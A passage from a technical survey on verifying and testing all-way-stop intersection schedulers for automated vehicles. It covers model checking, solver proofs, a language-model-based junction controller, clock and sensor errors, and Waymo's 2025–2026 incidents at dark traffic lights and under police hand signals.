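This proves only exclusion. The model lets both lights stay red forever, and Loos and Platzer leave liveness to future work. But the model allows any light timing that meets the conditions, so one proof covers many light controllers. The distance condition also matters for a stop-sign scheduler that can withdraw permission. Once a car has started to move, the scheduler may withdraw its permission only if the car can still stop at the line.

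### Searching every state of a small model

A *model checker* is a program that visits every state a model can reach and looks for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it outputs the sequence of states that led there. The method suits a *virtual traffic light*, in which the cars near a junction use radio to elect one car as leader, which tells the others when to go. The leader has only a few possible decisions, so the model can be small.

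The same is true of a scheduler at an all-way stop. Suppose that the model records which entrances have a waiting car and in what order those cars arrived, including ties. There are 150 possibilities:

| Cars waiting | Ways to choose their entrances | Orders of arrival, with ties | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 3 | 4 | 13 | 52 |
| 4 | 1 | 75 | 75 |

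The model must also record which cars are in the junction. If at most one car from each entrance can be inside, there are 16 combinations, which brings the total to 2,400 states. A computer can search them almost instantly. For LGSVL's scheduler, the search would find a two-car tie in which the car on the left goes first, whatever order the simulator created the cars in.

Model checking can also determine whether the scheduler guarantees progress, meaning that every waiting car eventually enters the junction. No recording can show this. A model with finitely many states must eventually repeat one, so if the scheduler can keep a car waiting forever, the model contains a loop of states in which that car never enters. The checker searches for such loops. It needs the assumption that every car in the junction eventually leaves, or it will report a loop in which a broken-down car blocks all the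 others.

The 2,400-state model has no distances or speeds, a weakness that Loos and Platzer criticize in finite-state models generally. In the model, a car is either in the junction or not, so it can't reveal that LGSVL's scheduler uses a smaller zone than the junction on the map. This mismatch caused most of the p1 failures in Li and Wang's test.

The leader election is another weak point of a virtual traffic light. Alpturer, Halpern and van der Meyden (2024), in *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Intersection Protocols*, criticise earlier designs for relying on such elections without considering communication failures. If messages get lost, two cars could both act as leader and give green to conflicting roads. A model checker finds this problem only if the model includes lost messages.

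### Leaving the proof to a solver

Asplund's *Automatically Proving the Correctness of Vehicle Coordination* uses Z3, a solver that looks for values that make a set of formulas true. To prove that cars can't crash, the user gives Z3 formulas that describe the assumptions and a crash. If Z3 establishes that no values make all of them true, a crash is impossible under those assumptions.

The protocol has no central scheduler. It divides the road into areas, and a car may enter an area only after exchanging messages with the other cars and obtaining exclusive access. Asplund models one car in detail and describes the others only by the actions they may take and the messages they may send, so the result holds for any number of cars. In the model, positions can take any value and time is continuous.

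Before proving anything about safety, Asplund checks that the model can always move on to another state. This guards against contradictory assumptions. No situation fits such assumptions, so the solver will "prove" any statement from them, an error similar to an empty test.

Whether the solver can prove that there are no crashes depends on how hard the car can brake and how far from the junction it must start braking if it doesn't yet have access. Asplund tried braking rates from 3 to 10 m/s² and distances from about 10 to 60 metres. With stronger brakes, the proof succeeds at shorter distances. The remaining combinations are "not proved" but may still be safe, since the solver may have failed to find a proof that exists.

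Asplund also proves a form of progress, with the extra assumption that every message arrives. If the other cars acknowledge a request quickly enough, the requesting car learns whether it has access within a fixed time, between 1 and 5 seconds in the cases tried. This guarantee is weaker than a limit on the time until the car enters. The protocol uses priorities to prevent cars from waiting for one another in a circle, but the proof doesn't cover entry in order of arrival.

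### Building the rules into the scheduler

A designer can derive a scheduler from the rules instead of proving that a finished one obeys them. In *synthesis*, a program takes the rules and a description of what the cars might do, then either constructs a scheduler that obeys the rules in every case or reports that none exists. Given p2 as Li and Wang wrote it, the program would report that none exists, because the cars can always arrive in a four-way tie. A tester would then know about the contradiction before simulating anything.

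Bozga and Sifakis (2024), in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, consider synthesis of limited practical value because it requires so much computation. Saraoglu, Pintscher and Janschek (2022), in Dresden, designed an intersection manager meant to be correct from the start. According to Munhoz Arfvidsson, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe Autonomous Intersection Management*, it uses automata to verify the zones where cars could collide. This applies the one-vehicle-at-a-time rule to parts of the junction.

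Any such method needs precise rules, and rules about traffic concern space as well as time. Temporal logic has no operators for space, so Li and Wang's formulas take "in the junction" from the map. *Multi-lane spatial logic* describes the road itself. Every car has a *reservation*, the stretch of lane that it needs for its body and its braking distance, and may also have a *claim*, a stretch it would like to use next. Exclusion then means that no two reservations overlap:

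∀c. ∀d. c ≠ d → ¬⟨re(c) ∧ re(d)⟩

The angle brackets mean "somewhere on the road", and re(c) means that the place belongs to car c's reservation. A reservation has a length, so cars are no longer reduced to points. In *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021), Schwammberger and Alves used a city-street version of the logic to write down three British junction rules. Once a rule is written down, someone still has to prove that a controller obeys it.

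### When a car waits for no reason

Alpturer and colleagues prove progress as well as exclusion, for junctions of any shape and any number of cars. In their model, time passes in rounds. Each incoming lane has a queue, and the car at the front can go or stay. A car that goes is through the junction by the next round. A list specifies which pairs of moves are *compatible*, such as two opposite cars going straight. The cars decide among themselves by radio which of them go, and an imaginary adversary chooses when they arrive, where they want to go and which messages fail.

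A correct protocol must meet three conditions:

- *Validity*: only a car at the front of its queue goes.
- *Safety*: if two cars go in the same round, their moves are compatible.
- *Liveness*: every car that reaches the front eventually goes.

Safety here is the version of the one-vehicle rule that only prevents vehicles on conflicting paths from being in the intersection together. If no pairs of paths are listed as compatible, this version is the same as p1. Liveness is the property added earlier to the tie rule. The proof assumes that no car breaks down and blocks its lane.

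These conditions still allow a very slow protocol, so Alpturer and colleagues define *unnecessary waiting*. A car waits unnecessarily if it is at the front of its lane and stays there in a round when it could have gone without conflicting with any car that did go. To avoid this, cars need information about the other lanes. If two lanes lead into one exit and the cars can't exchange messages, they can take turns by the clock, but then a car will sometimes wait during the other lane's turn even though that lane is empty.

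One might expect a protocol to be free of unnecessary waiting exactly when no other protocol is better. Suppose that one protocol is better than another if it never sends any car later, whatever the traffic, and sometimes sends one earlier. A protocol without unnecessary waiting is then always *optimal*, meaning that no other protocol is better. But Alpturer and colleagues found that an optimal protocol can still make a car wait for no reason. Their example works as follows:

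1. Car A stands alone at the junction and waits two rounds for nothing.
2. Cars B and C then arrive on other lanes. Their moves conflict with each other but not with A's.
3. If A is still there, B goes before C. If A was never there, C goes before B.

A better protocol would have to send A at once. But B and C can't receive messages from a car that is leaving, so when they arrive, they can't tell whether A was ever there. They must do the same thing in both cases, and in one of those cases B or C goes later than under the old protocol. The new protocol is faster for A but slower for another car, so by the definition it isn't better.

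Alpturer and colleagues therefore propose another way to compare two protocols, using only the first round in which they send different cars. One protocol is better if, in that round, it sends every car the other sends and at least one more. If every car shares everything it has recorded and no messages fail, the protocols that no other protocol beats are exactly those without unnecessary waiting. A similar result holds if only the front cars broadcast their lane and intended exit, and every decision depends only on the front cars.

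They also construct such a protocol. It starts from a simple policy that any car can follow, such as a fixed cycle of green phases. A car at the front goes if it *knows* one of two things, where knowing means that the fact is true in every situation consistent with the car's own data:

- The policy permits its move.
- Its move is compatible with those of all cars about to go with permission, and with those of all cars going without permission from lanes that come earlier in a rotating order.

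The proof assumes that the cars act synchronously and that each knows which moves the policy permits from its lane and which lane comes first in the rotation. Under these assumptions, the protocol is safe, and no other protocol beats it in the sense just described. It is also live if the policy permits every possible move again and again. A car that can't transmit can follow the basic policy, because the others deviate from it only when they know that doing so is safe.

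None of this guarantees order of arrival, which can conflict with avoiding unnecessary waiting. In the earlier example with three cars, cars 1 and 3 can cross together, but car 2 arrived before car 3. Holding car 3 back makes it wait unnecessarily, while letting it go breaks p3. The conflict disappears if only one car may cross at a time. The scheduler then avoids unnecessary waiting as long as it sends a car in every round when one is at the front, and it can always send the one that has waited longest.

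If only one car can cross at a time, a scheduler could also send cars from the north forever while a car in the east waits. The eastern car isn't waiting unnecessarily under the definition, because in each round it would have conflicted with the car that went. A tester therefore has to check liveness separately.

### A stop-sign policy with a safety proof

The other detailed analysis is closer to Li and Wang's test. Bozga and Sifakis give a driving policy for an all-way stop in which every car decides for itself. A car approaches so that it can stop at the sign, and it waits there until every other vehicle in the junction area

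- is at its own entrance,
- has a speed of zero, and
- stopped later than the car itself.

The car then crosses. The first two conditions make the car wait until the junction is empty, so they enforce p1. They also avoid the original formula's boundary problem, because they treat a car standing exactly at its entrance as waiting rather than crossing. The condition on stopping times enforces arrival order.

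To prove that this works, Bozga and Sifakis need only two functions describing each car's mechanics. The braking function B(v) gives the distance the car needs to stop from speed v. The speed-control function gives the greatest change of speed after which the car can still obey every speed limit ahead and stop where it has to. A stop sign counts as a speed limit of zero for a car at the sign.

Each car also has a *free space*, the stretch of its route that it may currently use. While it waits, this ends at the stop sign. Once it may cross, the free space can extend through the junction, up to the vehicle ahead or to the distance the car needs to stop from the speed limit. The proof has three steps:

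1. In a safe state, no two free spaces overlap, and every car can stop within its own.
2. In the next time step, every car stays within its free space, so no cars collide.
3. The state at the end of that step is safe too.

If the cars start in a safe state, they therefore remain safe forever. At an all-way stop, free spaces don't overlap. Two cars' free spaces could overlap only if both cars had begun to cross. If one is in the junction, it isn't standing at its entrance, so the other can't have permission. If both are at their entrances, each would have to have stopped before the other, which is impossible.

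The method is *compositional*, meaning Bozga and Sifakis prove each driving situation safe separately and then combine the results. Besides all-way stops, they cover open roads, merging, lane changes, yield signs and traffic lights. Because each car is responsible only for its own free space, the proof doesn't get longer with more cars. By contrast, in Loos and Platzer's work, adding a second car and a second light made the proofs that cars obey the lights more than 40 times as large.

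The proof relies on these assumptions:

- Stretches of ordinary road separate the junctions and merging points.
- A car's view ahead never shrinks, and a car at an entrance can see the whole junction.
- Speed limits never increase on the way to a junction.
- The time steps are short. If the lowest speed limit is 5 km/h and cars brake at 3.4 m/s², a step may last at most about 0.2 seconds.
- Every car perceives its surroundings correctly and follows the same rules.

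LGSVL's cars did not meet the requirement on speed control, so those that started 1 centimetre from the line crossed it. The policy allows only speeds from which the car can stop at the sign.

The proof doesn't cover ties. Its condition uses "later" rather than "later or at the same time", so two cars with equal stopping times would block each other forever. Bozga and Sifakis exclude this case and suggest settling it with a separate rule, such as a fixed ranking of the entrances. A ranking would resolve a tie between cars at all four entrances, but it could violate the right-of-way rule when only two cars tie. In the ranking north, east, south, west, a car in the north goes before one in the west, although the west entrance is on its right. Every ranking of four entrances gets at least one of the four neighbouring pairs wrong, so a ranking should settle only four-way ties.

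The theorem doesn't guarantee progress either. If the car at the head of the order broke down, it would hold up everyone else, and the system would still be safe. Bozga and Sifakis warn that an overcautious autopilot can cause deadlocks. They had not yet tried the method in simulation, and they want to add more detailed maps because the current ones treat a car's position as a single point on its route.

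### Reserving space and time

The monitors described earlier only observe. A *safety filter* restricts what vehicles may do, so that a violation can't occur as long as they obey it. Munhoz Arfvidsson and colleagues, at KTH in Stockholm, built one for an intersection manager that handles cars one after another, for example in the order of their requests. Car j must satisfy

◇g_j ∧ □c_j ∧ □¬(d_{j,1} ∨ d_{j,2} ∨ … ∨ d_{j,j−1}).

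The car must eventually reach its exit (g), always obey the traffic rules (c), and never enter a region reserved for any car before it (d). The sign ∨ means "or". A reserved region covers space and time, so two cars may use the same place at different times.

The system finds a region for each car in four passes:

1. In advance, it computes all the positions, speeds and times from which a car could reach its exit while staying on the road. It stores the result.
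2. When a car asks to cross, the system removes everything from which the car couldn't avoid the regions reserved for earlier cars.
3. It works forward from the place and time at which the car will enter, and keeps only what the car can reach from there.
4. It chooses the earliest possible time window for leaving, works backward from it, and drops everything that would miss the window.

After two passes, the region is safe but far too large. It would let a car crawl through the junction, and later cars would have to stay out of its way the whole time. The other two passes cut the region down to a narrow corridor, whose width depends on the length of the exit window. A longer window blocks more of the junction, but a very short one may be impossible to meet.

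While the car crosses, the system tells it how much it may accelerate or brake without leaving its corridor. In one example, a stationary car may not decelerate, while a car moving at 0.2 metres per second or more but below the speed limit may use its full range of acceleration.

Munhoz Arfvidsson and colleagues simulated three cars at a four-way junction in three scenarios, with exit windows of 2 seconds. In one scenario, two cars crossed in opposite directions at the same time. On a desktop computer with a graphics card, passes 2 to 4 took between 1.16 and 2.63 seconds per car, and computing the acceleration limits took less than 2 milliseconds on average. They conclude that this is fast enough for real use, which is clearly true for the acceleration limits. But the simulated speed limit was only about 0.6 metres per second, and a car at 10 metres per second would travel up to 26 metres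 while waiting for its corridor. If three cars made requests at once, the last would have to wait for all three calculations, which took a total of 6.75 seconds in the slowest scenario, so cars would have to make their requests well before the junction.

The filter enforces exclusion as long as the cars keep to their limits and move as the model predicts. It doesn't enforce p3, because priority only determines the order in which corridors are planned, and a later car may still enter earlier if its corridor avoids the others. Progress is only partly guaranteed. A car with a corridor can reach its exit, but a car may never get a corridor. If no safe entry exists at the requested time, the car has to negotiate again, so it can starve, as it can with first-come-first-served requests.

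### A language model that assigns right of way

*LIDSA*, the junction design without signals mentioned earlier, uses a language model to decide who goes first and ordinary programs to carry out and check its decisions. It works in four stages:

1. Once cars are within 400 metres of the junction, the system sends the language model a description of the leading car on each road. The description includes its intended turn, its priority class and the queue behind it.
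2. The model assigns each road one of three roles. CLEAR means go, YIELD means let a conflicting road go first, and SHARE means that two congested roads both proceed at reduced speed.
3. A program turns the roles into recommended speeds once per second. A yielding car gets a speed at which it should reach the line just after the other car has cleared the junction.
4. A "watchdog" checks whether two cars on conflicting paths are in the same tile of the junction. If so, it slows the later one to 2 metres per second until the tile is clear.

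The roles take effect 200 metres from the junction. A car at 50 km/h needs about 14 seconds to get from 400 to 200 metres, which gives the language model time to answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the model chosen for the traffic simulations, took 1.6 seconds on average in a preliminary test and assigned roles with 99.3% accuracy. The system also stores answers for use in similar situations. In medium traffic, 98.8% of decisions reused stored answers.

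*LIDSA* compares the average delay per car with that of several other methods, over three simulated hours for each level of traffic:

| Traffic | Fixed traffic lights (s) | Reservations (s) | Speed advice from a virtual signal (s) | LIDSA (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light | 25.1 | 15.1 | 23.8 | 10.5 |
| Medium | 203.7 | 87.2 | 72.9 | 22.2 |
| Heavy | 360.4 | 287.0 | 264.1 | 261.7 |

LIDSA's lead in medium traffic is large, but the comparison with reservations may favour LIDSA because cars in the reservation system could make requests only within 60 metres of the junction, while LIDSA began planning at 400 metres. In Dresner and Stone's own simulations of reservations, on different roads, average delays were well under a second.

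The bigger problem is that the watchdog's design doesn't support *LIDSA*'s claim that it prevents collisions even when the language model makes a mistake. The watchdog acts only when two cars are already in the same tile, and it lets the later one keep moving. It also runs just once per second. At full speed a car travels 13.9 metres in that time, so it could cross the whole 12-metre conflict zone between two checks. The published results include delays, queues and fuel consumption but no count of collisions.

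Two other features make a reliable check more important. When the queues are equal, SHARE gives cars on two conflicting roads the same speed, about 5.9 metres per second, so two cars at equal distances would reach the junction together. If the language model doesn't respond in time, the system gives CLEAR to every nearby road. This never happened in the simulations, but holding the cars back would be a safer default.

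A better check would run before the roles take effect. A program could reject any answer that gives CLEAR to two roads whose leading cars have conflicting paths, with several seconds left to ask the language model again or fall back on a fixed order. The program would also have to check that yielding cars arrive late enough. Keeping conflicting cars apart would then depend on a short program that someone can prove correct, however often the language model is wrong.

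In LIDSA, emergency vehicles go first, and the model settles other conflicts by priority class, then waiting time, then queue pressure, rather than by order of arrival. SHARE is supposed to keep vehicles on any road from waiting too long, but nothing guarantees that it does.

### How the methods compare

In this table, "exclusion" includes versions of the one-vehicle rule that let cars share the junction on separate paths or at separate times.

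| Method | Exclusion | Order of arrival | Right of way in ties | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loos and Platzer | Proved for two cars without length | No | No | No |
| Model checking of a stop-sign scheduler | Yes, but without distances or speeds | Yes | Yes, if the rule exempts four-way ties | Yes, if every car leaves the junction |
| Asplund | Proved for some braking rates and distances | No | No | Limit on the wait for a decision, if all messages arrive |
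| Alpturer and colleagues | Proved for conflicting paths | No | No, the lanes take turns | Proved, if the basic policy is fair and no car breaks down |
| Bozga and Sifakis | Proved for the whole junction | Follows from the entry condition | No, left to a separate rule | No |
| Munhoz Arfvidsson and colleagues | Enforced through reserved corridors | Only in planning, not in entry | No | Only for cars that have a corridor |
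| *LIDSA* | Not guaranteed | No | No | Not guaranteed |

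## Judging whether a pass in simulation holds on a real road

A simulator stores every car's exact position, runs on one clock and never loses a message. In Li and Wang's test, each car also followed a set route, and no car ignored the scheduler on purpose. For a scheduler that exchanges radio messages with cars at a real all-way stop, each of these assumptions can fail:

| Assumption | How it can fail | What breaks |
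| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact positions | A sensor places a car beyond the exit while its tail is still inside, and the scheduler sends in the next car | One-vehicle rule |
| Shared clock | A car's clock is fast, so the car seems to have stopped later than it did | Arrival-order rule and tie rule |
| Delivered messages | The scheduler never receives a car's report that it has arrived | Arrival-order rule and progress |
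| Known routes | A car signals right and goes straight | The path-based version of the one-vehicle rule, but none of p1, p2 and p3 |
| Obedient drivers | A driver enters without permission | Any of the three rules |

The effect of a lost message depends on its content. If a car's report that it has left the junction is lost, the scheduler holds every other car back, which stops progress but breaks none of the three rules. If the scheduler withdraws a permission and the car never receives the message, two cars can meet in the junction. One remedy is to make every permission expire after a few seconds and have the scheduler admit no other car until the permission has expired or its holder has crossed.

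In simulation, the monitor reads the cars' true positions, but on the road it may have only the scheduler's own data. If a sensor places a car beyond the exit too early, the scheduler and the monitor both treat the junction as empty, and the monitor reports a pass. A road test therefore needs a separate record of the cars' positions, such as the film that Al-Kaisy and Doruk took in Bozeman.

### A clock error of 0.2 seconds

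Suppose each car reports when it stopped, and its clock may be up to 0.2 seconds fast or slow. If one car's clock is fast and another's is slow, the gap between their reported times can be wrong by up to 0.4 seconds. The scheduler can be sure which car stopped first only if the reported times differ by more than that.

For example, cars A, B, C and D have reported stop times of 0, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.2 seconds. A and B could have stopped in either order, and so could C and D, but A and B both stopped before C and D. That leaves four of the 24 possible orders.

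The true gap needed for certainty is twice as long, because clock errors can make a gap look 0.4 seconds shorter than it was:

| True gap between two stops | Is the reported order correct? | Can the scheduler be sure of it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less than 0.4 s | Not always | Only sometimes |
| 0.4 to 0.8 s | Yes | Only sometimes |
| More than 0.8 s | Yes | Yes |

If two cars each stop at a random moment within the same minute, they stop less than 0.4 seconds apart about once in 75 meetings. At a real junction, the order of arrival would therefore be in doubt about eight times as often as the simulator produces a tie. Clock error also affects the tie rule. If the scheduler sorts arrivals into half-second steps, a clock that is 0.2 seconds off puts its car in the wrong step two times in five.

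The cars can avoid most of this error by reporting how long they have waited instead of when they stopped. Each car can measure its wait on its own clock, so the clocks don't need to agree. The remaining error comes from the time a message takes to arrive. Khayatian puts the longest delay of DSRC, a short-range radio standard for vehicles, at 0.1 seconds. With that delay, the order is certain whenever the stopping times the scheduler calculates differ by more than 0.1 seconds. If a message gets lost, the car can send another with its new waiting time and keep its place.

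### Safety margins around the vehicles

Khayatian studied position and timing errors in systems where an intersection manager assigns speeds to approaching cars. The manager treats each car as longer than it is, to allow for sensor errors. It also needs a margin for delay, because a car keeps moving while it waits for an answer. That extra margin is the longest possible time between request and answer, multiplied by the top speed:

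| | One-tenth scale model | Simulated full-size cars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car length | 0.6 m | 6 m |
| Top speed | 3.5 m/s | 22.3 m/s |
| Longest wait for an answer | 1.8 s | 1.1 s |
| Extra margin | 6.3 m | 24.5 m |
| Margin in car lengths | 10.5 | 4.1 |

In the simulation, 0.9 of the 1.1 seconds is the manager's computing time, so a faster program would shrink the margin more than a faster radio would.

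Khayatian's method Crossroads+ removes the margin for delay by fixing the moment at which a car responds:

1. The car synchronises its clock with the manager's.
2. At a set distance from the junction, it sends its position and speed with the time of measurement.
3. The manager replies with a new speed and a time to start changing to it. This start time is late enough for even the slowest answer to arrive.
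4. Until then the car keeps its old speed, so the manager can calculate where it will be.
5. If no answer comes in time, the car brakes and stops before the junction.

Khayatian ran each of ten traffic scenarios ten times with eight model cars. Crossroads+ handled 15% more traffic on average than a manager that used the long margin. In the simulation of full-size cars, the gain was 36% over that manager and 16% over a reservation system.

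A fixed starting time doesn't help if the car then moves differently from the manager's model. When Khayatian disturbed a model car's motor by 10% and changed its control settings by up to 10%, the car reached the junction 0.54 metres from its expected position, nearly its own length. Khayatian's next method, robust intersection management, therefore assigns a time and speed of arrival. Each car plans its own positions along the way and corrects any deviation. In a test with a disturbance, a model car slowed briefly but still arrived at the assigned time and speed.

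This method also works when the answer is late. In one simulated example, a car 15 metres away at 3 metres per second has to arrive after 4 seconds at 2.5 metres per second. Khayatian's equations give a peak speed of about 4.3 metres per second if the answer comes at once and about 4.8 if it takes 1.35 seconds. The car arrives at the same time and speed in both cases.

Not all of this carries over to a stop sign. Crossroads+ separates two cars at a crossing point by the time

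(length of the longest car + margin for sensor error) / slowest assigned speed.

At an all-way stop every car starts from zero speed, so the formula gives no finite gap. It also leaves out the cars' width. If two cars cross at right angles at the slowest speed, their corners can overlap even when all positions are exact, unless the margin is at least a car's width.

A stop-sign scheduler can instead wait until the previous car has left. Requiring that car to be another metre past the exit adds only about 0.1 seconds to the earlier estimate of 4.4 seconds per car. Slow messages add more delay. If the exit report and the next permission together take 1.1 seconds, the junction handles about 650 vehicles an hour instead of 815. The one-vehicle rule still holds, because the next car doesn't move until it has permission.

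### Human drivers

Khayatian's safety proof for Crossroads+ assumes that every car is automated and connected. A later method allows for a "rogue" vehicle that disobeys the intersection manager or sends it false data. Roadside sensors detect the rogue, and the manager tells the other cars to stop if they still can and to continue if they can't. Larger time gaps between cars keep the rogue from reaching them. According to Khayatian, the method prevents accidents inside the junction if there is only one rogue at a time. But at a stop sign with ordinary traffic, several cars may ignore the scheduler at once.

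To predict how often the arrival-order rule would hold in mixed traffic, a tester needs to know how often human drivers go out of turn. Data on stopping, such as the German recordings described earlier, are only a rough guide, because a driver who rolls over the line may still have gone in turn. Even a low rate would matter, since three human drivers who each went out of turn 5% of the time would break the order in about one meeting in seven.

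Some drivers also give up their turn on purpose. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes driving as social behaviour, in which people wave one another ahead at stop signs and improvise an order when traffic lights are down. A run in which one driver waves another through fails p3, even though the drivers agreed to the order.

In mixed traffic, it makes sense to judge the scheduler only on the cars it controls. It should never send a car into an occupied junction, or ahead of a car that arrived earlier and is still waiting to cross. If a human driver enters while a scheduled car is crossing, the one-vehicle-at-a-time property (p1) fails, but the scheduler is not at fault. The tester should still record such runs, because a scheduler that often sends cars in front of impatient drivers may need larger margins.

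### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned many junctions with traffic lights into all-way stops. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had 829 robotaxis in the area at some time between noon and 11 p.m. These cars decide when to cross without a central scheduler at the junction.

In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) says its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops. A car may first ask a remote employee to confirm that it can go, and then wait for the answer. This caused no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual number and answers took longer, so some cars stood still at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m.

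The fleet logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car couldn't proceed without outside help, by the Commission's definition. In more than 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself, so people had to retrieve the car in at most 63. Emergency workers moved two cars. Waymo points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as congestion, and that it can't always tell whether a car needed help.

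The problem Waymo describes is a failure of progress, since a two-minute stop far exceeds the 30-second deadline suggested earlier. Simulating one junction would probably not have revealed it, because it came from many cars sharing the same staff. If the staff can answer 40 requests a minute but receive 50, then after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to answer.

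Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in such requests. It can also mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. This reduces the load but makes the cars' own decisions at dark junctions more important. Waymo's account is not neutral, since the company was arguing that the event required no new rules. The account also omits how long individual stops lasted, although the Commission had asked for this.

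### When an officer directs traffic

An officer in the intersection can override all three rules. If the officer waves through a car that arrived last, the cars must break first-come-first-served order to obey.

Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and the other for junctions where people direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the filing date, 19 November 2026, from a company statement. Each recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

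The recall over hand signals followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that a Waymo followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Together, these accounts suggest that the car stopped as directed and set off again once it lost sight of the officer. Waymo completed a software update on 6 November, before filing the recall.

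A crash report to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes a similar situation in Austin, Texas, in May 2026. A Waymo stopped at a junction where police were directing traffic, waited for the cross traffic to clear, drove in and collided with another car. Nobody reported an injury. This may or may not be the collision that led to the recall. Stopping and waiting for a gap is reasonable at many junctions, but not where an officer decides who goes.

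To cover such cases, a tester can suspend p2 and p3 while an officer directs traffic, and add a rule with the weak "until":

∀a. ∀j.en. □[(a@j.en ∧ held(a)) → (a@j.en W released(a))]

Here a car is "held" when an officer has told it to stop and "released" when an officer has waved it on. The command stays in force when a lorry passes between the car and the officer, and a test should include this case, with the officer hidden for several seconds. But a car could wait forever if the officer leaves without releasing it, so it needs some way to get help. After a power cut, many cars may need help at once.

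### Combining simulation with road data

Road driving alone can't easily confirm a pass in simulation. If a scheduler handles n independent meetings of two cars without a violation, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 meetings without a violation. By the earlier estimate, about 50 of those would be ties, so for ties the tester could rule out only failure rates above about 6%.

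A tester can create any number of ties in simulation and make them more realistic by adding position errors, message delays and driver behaviour measured at the real junction. The scheduler should receive the data with these errors and delays, while the monitor should receive the exact values. The simulated cars must also accelerate and brake like real ones, which the cars in LGSVL did not. The tester can then increase each error until the scheduler breaks a rule, to find the scheduler's margin over the errors measured on the road.

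Even then, the tester has to keep checking after the scheduler is in use. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA is investigating whether a Waymo software update failed to stop the company's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. The 3/n estimate also holds only if meetings are independent, but in a power cut hundreds of cars can run into the same problem within an hour.
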